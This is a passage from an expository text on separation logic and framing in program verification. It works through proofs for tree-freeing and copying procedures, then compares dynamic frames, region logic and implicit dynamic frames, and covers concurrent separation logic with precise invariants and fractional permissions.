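{x ↦ − * y ↦ −}
if y = x + 1 then skip                 -- already adjacent
else if x = y + 1 then x := y          -- adjacent, with y first
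else (dispose(x); dispose(y); x := cons(1, 2))
{x ↦ −, −}
```

### Freeing a tree

The procedure deletetree, which O'Hearn also calls DispTree, frees a binary tree. In the notation of the earlier examples, with i and j as local variables, it is:

```
deletetree(p):
    if p is not an atom then
        i := [p]; j := [p + 1];      -- the two subtrees
        deletetree(i);
        deletetree(j);
        dispose(p); dispose(p + 1)   -- the root
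```

The specification of deletetree is {tree(p)} deletetree(p) {emp}. To verify a recursive procedure, one assumes the specification for the calls inside the body and proves it for the body. This isn't circular, because a run that finishes or faults contains only finitely many nested calls, so the specification holds first for the innermost calls and then for the calls that contain them.

If p is an atom, tree(p) is emp and the procedure does nothing, so emp still holds at the end. Otherwise, the proof is as follows, with the frame written beside each command that uses one.

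```
{tree(p)}
{∃l, r. p ↦ l, r * tree(l) * tree(r)}     -- unfold the definition
i := [p]; j := [p + 1];
{p ↦ i, j * tree(i) * tree(j)}
deletetree(i);                            -- frame: p ↦ i, j * tree(j)
{p ↦ i, j * emp * tree(j)}
{p ↦ i, j * tree(j)}
deletetree(j);                            -- frame: p ↦ i, j
{p ↦ i, j * emp}
{p ↦ i * p + 1 ↦ j}
dispose(p);                               -- frame: p + 1 ↦ j
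{p + 1 ↦ j}
dispose(p + 1)
{emp}
```

The two reads also use the frame rule, with the small axiom for reading, and Hoare's rule of consequence removes each emp. At the first recursive call, the precondition in the specification is only tree(i), but the assertion at that point also describes the root and the right subtree. The frame rule makes up the difference:

```
from    {tree(i)}                           deletetree(i)   {emp}
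infer   {tree(i) * p ↦ i, j * tree(j)}      deletetree(i)   {emp * p ↦ i, j * tree(j)}
```

The variables p, i and j appear in the frame. The call has its own local variables and does not modify p, i or j, so the proviso holds.

An example tree has its root at address 10, a left node at 20 and a right node at 30. Each node has two cells, and the leaves are atoms. The heap divides as follows at each call made by deletetree(10).

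| Call | Cells described by the precondition | Cells in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| deletetree(20) | 20, 21 | 10, 11, 30, 31 |
| deletetree(30) | 30, 31 | 10, 11 |

If both pointers in the root led to the node at 20, the first call would free that node and the second would fault. The precondition tree(p) excludes this case because of the * between the subtrees. Since the subtrees are disjoint, a separate rule for parallel programs would also allow the two calls to run at the same time.

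O'Hearn (2019) concludes that without the frame rule, one can verify deletetree only if its specification includes frame axioms in some form, as the older one did. In his earlier primer, he stresses that the issue is only how simple and direct the specifications and proofs are, not what a formal system can prove in principle.

### Copying a structure with shared nodes

The frame rule needs the rest of memory to be separate from the memory a call uses. When two parts of a data structure overlap, the proof may not be able to describe the rest as a frame. Reynolds's example is a procedure that copies a binary tree:

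```
copytree(i; j):
    if i is an atom then j := i
    else
        i₁ := [i]; i₂ := [i + 1];
        copytree(i₁; j₁);
        copytree(i₂; j₂);
        j := cons(j₁, j₂)
```

The argument before the semicolon is the root of the original, and the procedure sets the variable after it to the root of the copy. With tree τ i for a tree at i that represents the abstract tree τ, the specification is

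> {tree τ i} copytree(i; j) {tree τ i * tree τ j}

Its proof resembles the one for deletetree. For the first recursive call, the frame consists of the root and the right subtree, i ↦ i₁, i₂ * tree τ₂ i₂. For the second, it consists of the root, the left subtree and its copy.

The procedure also works on directed acyclic graphs. It never changes its input, and it simply copies a shared node more than once. So the following specification is also true, where the output is a tree without sharing:

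> {dag τ i} copytree(i; j) {dag τ i * tree τ j}

But the same proof does not work, because the two branches may overlap. The assertion about them before the first recursive call is therefore dag τ₁ i₁ ∧ dag τ₂ i₂. The frame rule could add dag τ₂ i₂ only if it held in memory separate from the left branch. Adding it with ∧ instead would use the rule of constancy, which is unsound for the heap.

A different way of applying the rules would not help, because the specification is too weak to use for the recursive call. It requires i₁ to represent the same abstract tree afterwards, but allows the procedure to rearrange the cells. Reynolds shows this with τ₁ = ((3·4)·(5·6)) and τ₂ = (5·6), where the second branch is a node inside the first. With addresses filled in, i₁ = 10 and i₂ = 30:

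| | Cells 10, 11 | Cells 20, 21 | Cells 30, 31 | Tree from i₁ | Tree from i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 30 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | ((3·4)·(5·6)) | (5·6) |
| After | 30, 20 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | ((3·4)·(5·6)) | (3·4) |

The nodes at 20 and 30 have exchanged their contents, and the root's pointers have changed to match. The structure at i₁ still represents τ₁, so the specification permits the change, but i₂ no longer represents τ₂. The real copytree doesn't make this change, but a proof about a recursive call can use only what the specification guarantees.

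Reynolds's repair is to add assertion variables, which stand for arbitrary assertions in the way that ordinary variables stand for values. With an assertion variable A, the specification becomes

> {A ∧ dag τ i} copytree(i; j) {A * tree τ j}

Any assertion that does not mention j can replace A. Whatever was true of the heap before the call must still be true of that part of memory afterwards, and the copy must occupy separate cells. Since A could list the contents of every cell, the specification no longer allows the exchange in the table. Choosing dag τ i for A gives the weaker specification above.

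Reynolds shows how to handle the first recursive call and leaves the rest of the proof to the reader. For an input that is not an atom, it can go like this:

```
{A ∧ dag (τ₁·τ₂) i}
i₁ := [i]; i₂ := [i + 1];
{A ∧ dag τ₁ i₁ ∧ dag τ₂ i₂}
copytree(i₁; j₁);                  -- use A ∧ dag τ₂ i₂ in place of A
{(A ∧ dag τ₂ i₂) * tree τ₁ j₁}
copytree(i₂; j₂);                  -- frame: tree τ₁ j₁
{A * tree τ₁ j₁ * tree τ₂ j₂}
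j := cons(j₁, j₂)
{A * tree (τ₁·τ₂) j}
```

At the first call, the fact about the second branch becomes part of the assertion that the procedure must preserve, so the branches may overlap. The frame rule still handles the finished copy of the first branch, which is separate from everything else. But the specification again has to state that existing memory stays unchanged, which was unnecessary in the tree version.

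### Completeness

Soundness means that the frame rule never leads from a true triple to a false one. One can also ask whether it is strong enough to derive everything that a specification implies about the rest of memory. The abstract by Yang and O'Hearn claims that the rule is "in a sense" complete, and Reynolds gives the exact statement. Suppose that all we know about a command C is that one triple {P} C {Q} is true. If another triple {P′} C {Q′} follows from this knowledge, then one can derive it from {P} C {Q} with four rules:

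- the frame rule;
- the rule of consequence;
- auxiliary variable elimination, which turns {P} C {Q} into {∃v. P} C {∃v. Q} when v does not occur in C;
- substitution, which replaces variables by other expressions, with restrictions that prevent two modified variables from becoming the same.

Here "follows" means that the second triple is true of every command C that satisfies the first. For O'Hearn's unknown command, which sets cell 10 to 25, the four rules can therefore derive every conclusion about cell 11, or any other cell, that follows from its specification. A procedure's author does not have to add separate clauses about memory that the procedure doesn't use.

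Yang's theorem about the small axioms uses the same rules, but it is a stronger claim about fewer commands because it covers every true triple about those commands. For an arbitrary procedure, the known triple may describe only part of what the procedure does, and the rules cannot recover the rest. The completeness result for the frame rule concerns partial correctness, so it does not cover termination.

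The first specification of copytree for graphs is too weak to verify the recursive call. A procedure that exchanged the nodes at 20 and 30 could satisfy that specification and still violate the triple needed for the call, so no sound rule could derive the triple from the specification alone.

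## Modifies clauses and dynamic frames

In separation logic, a procedure may change only the memory its precondition describes. An older approach is to list everything the procedure may change in a separate part of the specification, called a modifies clause. The verifier then assumes that the rest stays the same.

*The dynamic frames theory* (Kassios, 2011) begins with a procedure that adds 1 to a variable x. The postcondition x′ = x + 1, where x′ is the final value of x, does not constrain other variables, so a caller that has just set y to 0 cannot prove that y is still 0 afterwards. If the program's only variables are x, y and z, one can add y′ = y ∧ z′ = z. But someone writing a library procedure does not know what variables its callers will have. The clause "modifies x" solves this, because each caller can translate it into equations for its own variables. *Local Reasoning for Global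 Invariants, Part I* (Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, 2013) describes such a clause as an abbreviation for a postcondition that every location not listed in the clause keeps its initial value.

### A counter and a list

The notation below is a simplified form of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The counter resembles the memory cell in Ferreira's *Software Specification* course slides (2019).

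```
class Counter {
    var n: int;
    method Inc()
        modifies this
        ensures n == old(n) + 1
    { n := n + 1; }
}

class List {
    var items: seq<int>;
    function Len(): int
        reads this
    { |items| }
}
```

Here `this` is the object whose method is running, `old(n)` is the value of n before the call, and `|items|` is the length of the sequence. A function cannot change memory, so it can appear in specifications. Its reads clause lists the objects its value may depend on.

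For each method, the verifier checks that the body writes only to objects in the modifies clause or objects that the method itself has allocated. The same limit applies to every method that the body calls. Inc writes only to this.n, so it passes. For a function, the verifier checks that the body reads only fields of objects in the reads clause.

In return, a caller of c.Inc() gains a fact about all other objects. For every object o that existed before the call and every field f,

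> o ≠ c ⇒ o.f = old(o.f)

If l is a list with l.Len() == 3 before a call to Inc, the equation still holds afterwards. Len reads only l, Inc modifies only c, and c and l are different objects because they belong to different classes. The proof does not use the body of either method.

A modifies clause is unconditional. If Inc stopped counting at 100, its clause would still be `modifies this`, and a postcondition would describe the exception. According to Banerjee and colleagues, this simplicity means that one can show that a fact still holds after a call just by comparing two sets of locations, and that the effect of a sequence of commands is often just the union of their individual effects.

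### Hidden and newly allocated objects

Suppose the author of List replaces the sequence with linked nodes and uses a Counter to store the length:

```
class List {
    var head: Node?;        // null for the empty list
    var size: Counter;      // number of nodes
    function Len(): int
        reads this, size
    { size.n }
}
```

The caller's proof no longer works, because if c is l.size, then c.Inc() changes l.Len() from 3 to 4. The precondition c ≠ l.size would rule this out, but callers would then depend on a private field and need new specifications whenever the implementation changed. In this situation, two values that look independent to a caller have representations that share memory. Kassios attributes the name "abstract aliasing" to Leino and Nelson.

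The nodes cause another problem because the program allocates them as it runs, so no fixed list of names covers them. A method that adds 1 to every item must write to head, head.next, head.next.next and so on.

### Dynamic frames

Kassios (2006), in *Dynamic Frames*, made the set of locations itself a value that can appear in specifications. A dynamic frame is a set of locations that a command may change or on which a value depends. It is dynamic because the set can change as the program runs. In separation logic, "frame" instead means the part of the state that a command leaves alone.

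In Dafny, one usually stores the set in a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and does not affect execution:

```
class List {
    ghost var rep: set<object>;     // the list and every object it uses
    function Valid(): bool
        reads this, rep
    function Len(): int
        requires Valid()
        reads this, rep
    method Add(x: int)
        requires Valid()
        modifies rep
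        ensures Valid() && Len() == old(Len()) + 1
        ensures fresh(rep - old(rep))
}
```

Valid is the invariant of the data structure. It includes the condition that the list, its counter and its nodes are all in rep. The last line means that any object Add puts into rep is newly allocated. A caller can now use the list without knowing how it works:

```
method Client(c: Counter, l: List)
    requires l.Valid() && c !in l.rep
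    modifies c, l.rep
{
    var k := l.Len();
    c.Inc();
    assert l.Len() == k;
    l.Add(5);
    c.Inc();
    assert l.Len() == k + 1;
}
```

The first assertion follows from what Kassios calls the value preservation theorem. Let f and g be sets of locations and D an expression. A set g frames D if D keeps its value whenever the locations in g keep theirs. Then

> (the command modifies only f) ∧ (g frames D) ∧ (f and g are disjoint) ⇒ D′ = D

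The theorem holds because the command preserves every allocated location outside f. These locations include all of g, so D keeps its value. To apply it, the implementer shows that the command modifies only f, without knowing about g or D, and the caller shows that f and g are disjoint and that g frames D.

The second assertion needs a further step because l.Add(5) has added a node to l.rep, and the caller must know that c is still outside the set. Add puts only new objects into rep, and c already existed, so c remains outside. Kassios proves more generally that two disjoint sets f and g stay disjoint if the command modifies only locations in f, f grows only by unused locations, and g is self-framing, which means that the contents of the locations in g determine which locations belong to g.

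Leino and Nelson's system imposes the rule about growth on every program, whereas Kassios allows exceptions. In his list class, the method paste appends a second list to the first by redirecting one pointer, so the first list's set then includes existing nodes of the second. The specification of paste requires the two sets to be disjoint beforehand and permits changes to both. Another method, cut, splits a list in two. Kassios verifies a caller that uses cut and then paste to move a list's first item to the end, and shows that the combination changes no existing memory outside the original list.

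### Region logic

Banerjee and colleagues build explicit footprints into a Hoare logic, which they call region logic. A region is a set of object references. If r is a region, r‘f stands for the f fields of the objects in r, so {p, q}‘size is the pair of locations p.size and q.size. Each triple has a list of effects, and the frame rule is, in outline:

If {P} C {Q} holds with write effects W, and F reads no location or variable in W in any state satisfying P ∧ F, then {P ∧ F} C {Q ∧ F} also holds with write effects W.

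The rule uses the ordinary ∧, as the rule of constancy does, but its proviso covers memory as well as variables. For the write x.val := 4 with the frame y.val = 3, the write effect is {x}‘val and the frame's read effect is {y}‘val. These are disjoint only if x ≠ y, so the precondition must include x ≠ y. The command may read locations that F describes but not write to them.

The main example is a tree in which each object has a field size for the number of its descendants. The method b.add(c) attaches c under b and then updates size in every ancestor of b. To show that d.size stays the same, a caller needs more than the condition d ≠ b, since d may be an ancestor of b. The write effect must therefore describe the set of ancestors. Automatic provers have difficulty with definitions that follow parent pointers any number of times, so region logic uses ghost fields that contain regions.

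The effect of two commands run in sequence is not always the union of their separate effects. If the first command adds p to a region r and the second writes to r‘f, the second command's effect includes p.f. But r‘f does not include p.f when it is evaluated in the initial state, because p was not yet in r. Kassios also has a theorem for this case, which allows the second command's set to contain locations that were unused at the start.

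Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018), in *A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls*, extend the logic with read effects for functions that appear in specifications. In their example, a program creates two cells c and d, sets them to 5 and 6, and asserts that c.get() is still 5. The function get reads the footprint of its cell, and set writes to it. A public invariant states that different cells have disjoint footprints, so setting d does not change the result of c.get(), and the assertion holds. Functions can also make a specification contradictory. If a specification requires the result of f(x) to equal f(x) + 1, a verifier can prove anything by assuming that specification. The paper notes that the interaction between memory, framing and such functions has led to soundness bugs in working verifiers.

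### Implicit dynamic frames

With dynamic frames, one writes the footprint separately from the facts about it. Smans, Jacobs and Piessens proposed implicit dynamic frames in 2009 to avoid this. Their logic has an assertion acc(x.f), which stands for permission to access the field f of x:

```
method Inc()
    requires acc(this.n)
    ensures  acc(this.n) && n == old(n) + 1
```

The body may use a field only if it has permission, so the footprint is at most this.n and no modifies clause is needed. An assertion must be self-framing, which here means it includes permission for every location it reads. For example, acc(c.n) && c.n == 5 is self-framing, but c.n == 5 alone is not.

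Chalice, a verifier for concurrent programs, handles a method call in two steps. It first exhales the precondition, which means checking it and taking the permissions in it away from the caller. It then inhales the postcondition, which means giving the caller the permissions in it and assuming the facts there. Suppose the caller has acc(c.n) and acc(d.n), and Chalice can prove that d.n is 3 before the call c.Inc(). The call takes away only acc(c.n), so Chalice can prove that d.n is still 3 afterward.

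Chalice's && is not ordinary conjunction. Permissions on its two sides add up, and no one can have full permission to the same field twice, so acc(c.n) && acc(d.n) implies c ≠ d. This is how separating conjunction behaves, and Parkinson and Summers, in *The Relationship between Separation Logic and Implicit Dynamic Frames*, make the connection exact. Separation logic evaluates an assertion on a portion of the heap, whereas in implicit dynamic frames the heap is total and a separate permission mask records which locations are accessible. Parkinson and Summers define one logic that contains both languages and prove that its total-heap semantics agrees with the standard semantics of separation logic. The separation logic assertion that x.f contains v becomes

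> acc(x.f) * x.f = v

They also prove that the two methods produce equivalent proof obligations. Chalice, which relies on a first-order prover, can therefore check separation logic specifications that use only the connectives most tools support, which do not include the magic wand. The result applies to the intuitionistic version of the logic, which suits languages with garbage collection.

### Frame Logic

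Murali, Peña and colleagues (2019), in *A First-Order Logic with Frames*, compute footprints from ordinary formulas. Their Frame Logic adds to first-order logic a support operator Sp, where Sp(α) is the set of locations on which the truth of α depends:

```
Sp(next(x) = y)     =   {x}
Sp(α ∧ β)           =   Sp(α) ∪ Sp(β)
Sp(α ∨ β)           =   Sp(α) ∪ Sp(β)
Sp(¬α)              =   Sp(α)
Sp(ite(γ: α, β))    =   Sp(γ) ∪ Sp(α)   if γ is true
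                        Sp(γ) ∪ Sp(β)   otherwise
```

The last construct means "if γ then α else β". With it, one can define a list:

> list(x) := ite(x = nil: true, ∃z: z = next(x). list(z) ∧ x ∉ Sp(list(z)))

If node 10 points to node 20, the last node, then Sp(list(10)) is {10, 20}. The frame theorem of this logic is that α keeps its truth value under any change to memory outside Sp(α). Separating conjunction α * β becomes an abbreviation for α ∧ β ∧ (Sp(α) ∩ Sp(β) = ∅).

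In Frame Logic, every formula has exactly one support in a given state, whether true or false. In separation logic, x ↦ 1 ∨ y ↦ 2 can be true of two different one-cell heaps. The support in Frame Logic always includes both cells, which can make it larger than necessary. Murali and colleagues added the if-then-else construct for this reason. They also show how to translate into Frame Logic a fragment of separation logic whose formulas each determine a smallest heap.

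### One procedure in both styles

Murali, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *FO-Complete Program Verification for Heap Logics*, use a recursive procedure that reverses the list at x and puts it in front of the list at y:

```
RevPrepend(x, y):
    if x = nil then return y
    t := x.next;              -- save the address of the next node
    x.next := y;              -- put this node in front of the list at y
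    return RevPrepend(t, x)   -- go on with the remaining nodes
```

For the lists 1, 2 and 3, 4, the result is 2, 1, 3, 4. In separation logic, one can specify the procedure in one line:

> {list α x * list β y} ret := RevPrepend(x, y) {list (α†·β) ret}

With dynamic frames, where ret is the result, Nodes(x) is the set of nodes in the list at x and `!!` means that two sets are disjoint, a specification is:

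```
requires List(x) && List(y) && Nodes(x) !! Nodes(y)
modifies Nodes(x)
ensures  List(ret)
ensures  Items(ret) == Reverse(old(Items(x))) + old(Items(y))
ensures  Nodes(ret) == old(Nodes(x) + Nodes(y))
```

The functions List, Items and Nodes also need reads clauses. Suppose the caller has a third list, at w, that is separate from the other two. In separation logic, the frame rule guarantees that this list stays the same and remains separate from the result. In the second specification, the modifies clause guarantees that w's list stays the same, but only the last line guarantees that the result doesn't overlap it. Without that line, the procedure still passes verification, and the omission shows up only when a caller needs the missing guarantee.

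The modifies clause does give the caller something extra. It lists only x's nodes, so y is still the start of a list with its original items, even though the result now runs into that list. The postcondition in separation logic does not include this fact. One can recover it with a smaller specification, in which the result is a list segment that ends with a pointer to y:

> {list α x} ret := RevPrepend(x, y) {list α† (ret, y)}

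The frame rule then preserves list β y.

### Annotation burden

Ghost variables have to be kept up to date. The body of Add in the List class needs an extra line for the proof:

```
var node := new Node(x, head);
head := node; size.Inc();
rep := rep + {node};            // ghost update
```

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They write that separation logic's specifications are concise because they use separating conjunction and leave footprints implicit in preconditions, and that region logic does without both so that it can use ordinary first-order logic. Kassios avoids ghost updates by defining rep as a function of the state, but then he has to prove by induction that the set frames the list's contents. Implicit dynamic frames and Frame Logic are closer to separation logic in that neither needs a separate modifies clause.

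### Overlapping structures

Explicit sets have an advantage when structures share memory. The procedure copytree, which copies a binary tree, also works on graphs with shared nodes, but its specification in separation logic then needs an assertion variable to guarantee that the input stays the same. With modifies clauses, one simply leaves the clause out:

```
method CopyTree(i) returns (j)
    requires Dag(i)
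    ensures  Tree(j) && Shape(j) == Shape(i) && fresh(Nodes(j))
```

A method without a modifies clause may allocate objects but may not change existing ones. The first recursive call therefore cannot change the second branch, even if the branches overlap. The second call cannot change the first copy, which already exists when that call starts.

Another example is Kassios's iterator, which marks a position in a list. The position depends on both the iterator's own memory and the list's. Advancing an iterator modifies only its own memory, so two iterators can use the same list without affecting each other. In basic separation logic, * cannot join two assertions that both describe the whole list. Fractional permissions solve this by dividing read access to the list between the assertions.

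Separation logic is simpler than dynamic frames for structures that do not overlap, because the frame rule keeps them separate across calls. With dynamic frames, the prover has to show again that the structures' sets of locations are disjoint each time a set changes.

### Automatic provers

Many verifiers translate programs and specifications into first-order formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas, combined with theories such as arithmetic, can be satisfied. Explicit footprints suit this approach because framing becomes one more formula. In the method of Murali and colleagues, each write or call adds a condition of this form for every recursive predicate:

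> ∀u. X ∩ Sp(list(u)) = ∅ ⇒ (list′(u) ⇔ list(u))

Here X is the set of locations that may have changed, and list′ is the predicate evaluated on the new heap. In RevPrepend, the write x.next := y gives X = {x}. Neither the list at t nor the one at y contains x, so both remain lists. Node x now points to the list at y, so x also starts a list, which establishes the precondition of the recursive call. For that call, X is the support of the precondition.

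Separating conjunction is harder to translate. To show that P * Q implies R * S, a prover must show that for every split of the heap that satisfies P * Q, there is a split that satisfies R * S. This involves both "for all" and "there exists" over sets of locations. Murali and colleagues prove that separation logic is incomplete for this reason, meaning that no sound procedure can eventually prove every valid formula. The result holds even without the magic wand, and even with infinite heaps and a weaker reading of recursive definitions.

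Murali and colleagues offer two alternatives, a fragment of Frame Logic and a version of separation logic in which each formula determines at most one heap. For both, their procedure eventually proves every claim that is true under all solutions of the recursive definitions. Programmers normally intend only the smallest solution, but in some other solutions an infinite chain of nodes counts as a list. The user must therefore supply an inductive lemma for any proof that depends on lists being finite. The new separation logic also gives disjunction a different meaning, although the benchmark programs needed only if-then-else. The researchers report that their tools verified a suite of common data-structure programs efficiently.

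The incompleteness theorem does not show how often a prover will fail on ordinary programs. Murali and colleagues cite evidence that such failures occur in practice, but they note that separation logic is widely used in interactive provers, where a person can choose how to split the heap. Parkinson and Summers's translation also allows a first-order tool to check many separation logic specifications by turning points-to assertions into permissions.

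## Ownership, permissions and hidden module state

The precondition of a triple limits the memory that a command may use. Separation logic applies the same idea to concurrent threads, and to modules whose internal data the rest of a program should not touch. Permission to use a cell can pass between threads, or between a module and the rest of the program, during execution, so a proof has to track which of them may use each cell.

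### Threads with separate memory

Let C₁ ‖ C₂ be a program that runs C₁ and C₂ at the same time, as two threads with one store and one heap between them. The concurrency rule is

> from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} infer {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ‖ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}

provided neither command modifies a variable that occurs in the other command or its assertions. The separating conjunction gives each thread its own cells. This excludes data races, in which two threads access the same cell at the same time and at least one of them writes to it.

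In deletetree, the procedure that frees a binary tree, the two recursive calls work on separate subtrees, so they can run in parallel:

```
{p ↦ i, j * tree(i) * tree(j)}
    {tree(i)}              {tree(j)}
    deletetree(i)     ‖    deletetree(j)
    {emp}                  {emp}
{p ↦ i, j * emp * emp}
{p ↦ i, j}
```

The concurrency rule combines the specifications of the two calls, and the frame rule adds the root.

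If the rule used ∧ instead of *, one thread could change a cell that the other thread's assertions describe, and the rule would fail for the same reason as the rule of constancy.

Hoare proposed a rule with ∧ in 1972, along with restrictions on variables to prevent interference. According to O'Hearn (2019), when Hoare saw the version with * he exclaimed, "We can prove parallel quicksort!" Parallel quicksort and mergesort work on two parts of an array at once. Brookes and O'Hearn explain in *Concurrent Separation Logic* (2016) that Hoare's rule could not handle this because it treated a write to one element as a write to the whole array. A method that Susan Owicki and David Gries published in 1976 allows threads to interfere, but the prover must check that no thread invalidates another's proof. With *, each half of the array is a separate resource, so there is no interference to check.

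### Passing a pointer between threads

In most concurrent programs, threads also need to communicate. O'Hearn's standard example is a buffer that can hold one pointer. A sender allocates a cell and puts its address in the buffer, and a receiver takes the address out and frees the cell.

```
put(x):  with buf when ¬full do (c := x; full := true)
get(y):  with buf when full  do (y := c; full := false)
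```

The command `with r when B do C` is a conditional critical region. It waits until B is true and no other thread is in a region for the resource r, and then runs C. Here the resource is buf, with the variables c and full, and full is initially false.

Each resource has a resource invariant, an assertion about the memory that belongs to the resource while no thread is using it. For the buffer, the invariant is

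> R  =  (full ∧ c ↦ −) ∨ (¬full ∧ emp)

so the buffer owns the cell at c when it is full, and otherwise owns nothing. A thread that enters the region gains the memory described by the invariant and must restore the invariant before it leaves:

> from {(P * R) ∧ B} C {Q * R} infer {P} with r when B do C {Q}

The proofs of the two operations are:

```
{x ↦ −}                           {emp}
with buf when ¬full do            with buf when full do
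    {(x ↦ − * R) ∧ ¬full}             {(emp * R) ∧ full}
    {x ↦ −}                           {c ↦ −}
    c := x; full := true              y := c; full := false
    {full ∧ c ↦ −}                    {¬full ∧ y ↦ −}
    {emp * R}                         {y ↦ − * R}
{emp}                             {y ↦ −}
```

In the proof of put, the cell passes to the buffer in the step from full ∧ c ↦ − to emp * R. This step is an application of the rule of consequence, and the program does nothing at that point. With these specifications, the proof of the whole program is short:

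```
{emp}                  {emp}
x := cons(0);          get(y);
{x ↦ −}                {y ↦ −}
put(x)            ‖    dispose(y)
{emp}                  {emp}
```

Suppose the new cell has address 10. The run then goes as follows.

| After | x | Heap | Owner of cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := cons(0) | 10 | 10: 0 | sender |
| put(x) | 10 | 10: 0 | buffer |
| get(y) | 10 | 10: 0 | receiver |
| dispose(y) | 10 | empty | none |

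After put(x), the sender's assertion is emp, although cell 10 is still in the heap and x still contains its address. So emp now means "I own nothing" rather than "the heap is empty", where owning a cell means having the right to access it. Likewise, x ↦ − now means "I own the cell at x". If the sender ran [x] := 5 after put(x), the proof would fail because a write needs x ↦ −. It should fail, since the receiver might be freeing the cell at that moment.

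The same reading applies to ordinary locks. Gotsman, Berdine and Cook (2011), in *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic*, give one axiom for acquiring a lock with invariant I and one for releasing it:

```
{emp}  acquire(ℓ)  {I}
{I}    release(ℓ)  {emp}
```

These resemble the axioms for allocating and freeing memory.

### Soundness and precise invariants

O'Hearn justified the logic with two informal principles. A piece of code can access only the memory it owns, and at any time one can divide the memory into parts owned by each thread and each free resource. Proving the logic sound was difficult because ownership exists only in a program's proof. A real lock operation usually changes a single bit, and the machine's state doesn't record which memory cells go with the lock. The existing mathematical models of concurrent programs described steps on the whole memory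 and had no pointers. O'Hearn tried to prove soundness for several months in 2001 and 2002 without success, then asked Stephen Brookes, a specialist in the semantics of concurrency, for help.

Meanwhile, Reynolds found that the rules were unsound as they stood. His counterexample uses Hoare's conjunction rule, by which {P₁} C {Q₁} and {P₂} C {Q₂} give {P₁ ∧ P₂} C {Q₁ ∧ Q₂}. Let the invariant of r be `true`, which any heap satisfies. Let C be the command `with r when true do skip`, which does nothing, and let one stand for 10 ↦ −. Then:

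```
{emp ∨ one}   C   {emp}          critical region rule
{one}         C   {emp}          consequence
{emp}         C   {emp}          consequence
{one}         C   {one}          frame rule, adding one
{one}         C   {emp ∧ one}    conjunction rule
```

The critical region rule applies because (emp ∨ one) * true and emp * true both hold for every heap. But no heap satisfies emp ∧ one, so the last triple implies that C never finishes, which is false. The thread leaves cell 10 with the resource in the proof of {one} C {emp}, but keeps the cell in the proof of {one} C {one}. The invariant `true` permits both, and the conjunction rule combines two incompatible divisions of the same heap.

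The remedy is to require precise invariants. An assertion is precise if, for any store and heap, at most one portion of the heap satisfies it. For example, x ↦ 0 is precise, but x ↦ 0 ∨ emp is not, because both the cell and the empty heap satisfy it. The buffer's invariant is also a disjunction, but it is precise because the value of full determines which case applies.

Brookes proved in 2004 that the logic is sound with precise invariants. If a concurrent program has a provable triple and starts in a state where the precondition and the resource invariants hold for separate parts of the heap, then it has no data races or memory faults and satisfies its postcondition if it finishes. His proof describes a program by sequences of actions, interpreted both as changes to the whole heap and as changes to the part that one thread owns. A lemma shows that, if there are no races, every interleaved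 run splits into local runs of the threads, which affect each other only through the protected resources.

Vafeiadis (2018) notes in *CSL soundness* that the original soundness proof had a flaw involving the conditions on variables, but later proofs established soundness by other methods. Brookes and O'Hearn received the 2016 Gödel Prize for the logic. The citation, EATCS's *2016 Gödel Prize*, mentions Reynolds's counterexample and the use of precise assertions to repair the rules.

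A simpler proof, in Vafeiadis's *Concurrent separation logic and operational semantics* (2011), builds ownership into the meaning of a triple. Let h be the heap that the command C owns, J the resource invariant and Q the postcondition. Every command is safe for zero steps. It is safe for n + 1 steps if these conditions hold for every shared heap hᴊ that satisfies J and every heap hꜰ that belongs to the rest of the system, all disjoint:

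- If C has finished, Q is true of h.
- C cannot fault on h · hᴊ · hꜰ.
- After any single step, the new heap is h′ · hᴊ′ · hꜰ, where J is true of hᴊ′ and the rest of C, which now owns h′, is safe for n more steps.

The triple {P} C {Q} is true if C is safe for any number of steps from every h that satisfies P. Because hꜰ must stay the same at each step, the frame rule follows without the separate assumptions of safety monotonicity and the frame property. Vafeiadis checked the proof with the Isabelle proof assistant.

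This definition also shows where precision matters. After a step, there may be several choices of hᴊ′, and two proofs about the same program may choose differently. If J is precise, there is only one choice. Vafeiadis and Gotsman et al. both show that precision is unnecessary without the conjunction rule.

This is useful because automatic tools often infer imprecise invariants. A common definition of a list segment from x to y allows the segment to pass through y before it ends there. If cell 10 points to 20, cell 20 to 30 and cell 30 back to 20, then cell 10 alone is a segment from 10 to 20, and so are all three cells together. Tools use this definition because some implications between assertions hold under it but not under a precise definition.

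### Sharing a cell for reading

Exclusive ownership is stricter than necessary. Two threads can safely read the same cell at the same time if neither writes to it, but the concurrency rule cannot give x ↦ 7 to both. Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues solve this with fractional permissions in *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic* (2005). The idea was John Boyland's, and they received it as the hint "½ + ½ = 1".

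Let x ↦(z) v mean that x contains v and that the owner of the assertion has a share z of the cell, where z is greater than 0 and at most 1. One can split a share and put it back together:

> x ↦(z) v * x ↦(z′) v  is equivalent to  x ↦(z + z′) v

as long as the sum is at most 1. Any share is enough to read the cell, but writing to it or freeing it requires the whole. In this program, two threads read the same cell:

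```
{emp}
x := cons(7);
{x ↦(1) 7}
{x ↦(½) 7 * x ↦(½) 7}
    {x ↦(½) 7}                 {x ↦(½) 7}
    y := [x] − 1          ‖    z := [x] + 1
    {x ↦(½) 7 ∧ y = 6}         {x ↦(½) 7 ∧ z = 8}
{x ↦(1) 7 ∧ y = 6 ∧ z = 8}
dispose(x)
{emp ∧ y = 6 ∧ z = 8}
```

Neither thread can write to the cell, since each has only half the permission. Each can also rely on the cell's value staying the same, because no other thread can have full permission while it holds its half. After both threads finish, the two halves combine into a full permission again, and the program may free the cell.

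The sizes of the shares have no other significance, so a tenth permits as much as nine tenths. But no share must go missing, because if a thread lost its half, the program could never free the cell.

Fractional permissions work well when a program splits into threads and later joins them again. They are less convenient for the readers-and-writers problem, in which any number of threads may read data at once but a writer needs exclusive access. The usual solution counts the current readers. The first reader locks writers out, and the last to leave lets them in again. Bornat and colleagues handle this with counting permissions. A source permission records how many read permissions have been split off from it and not yet returned. When that number is zero, the source is a full permission that a writer can use.

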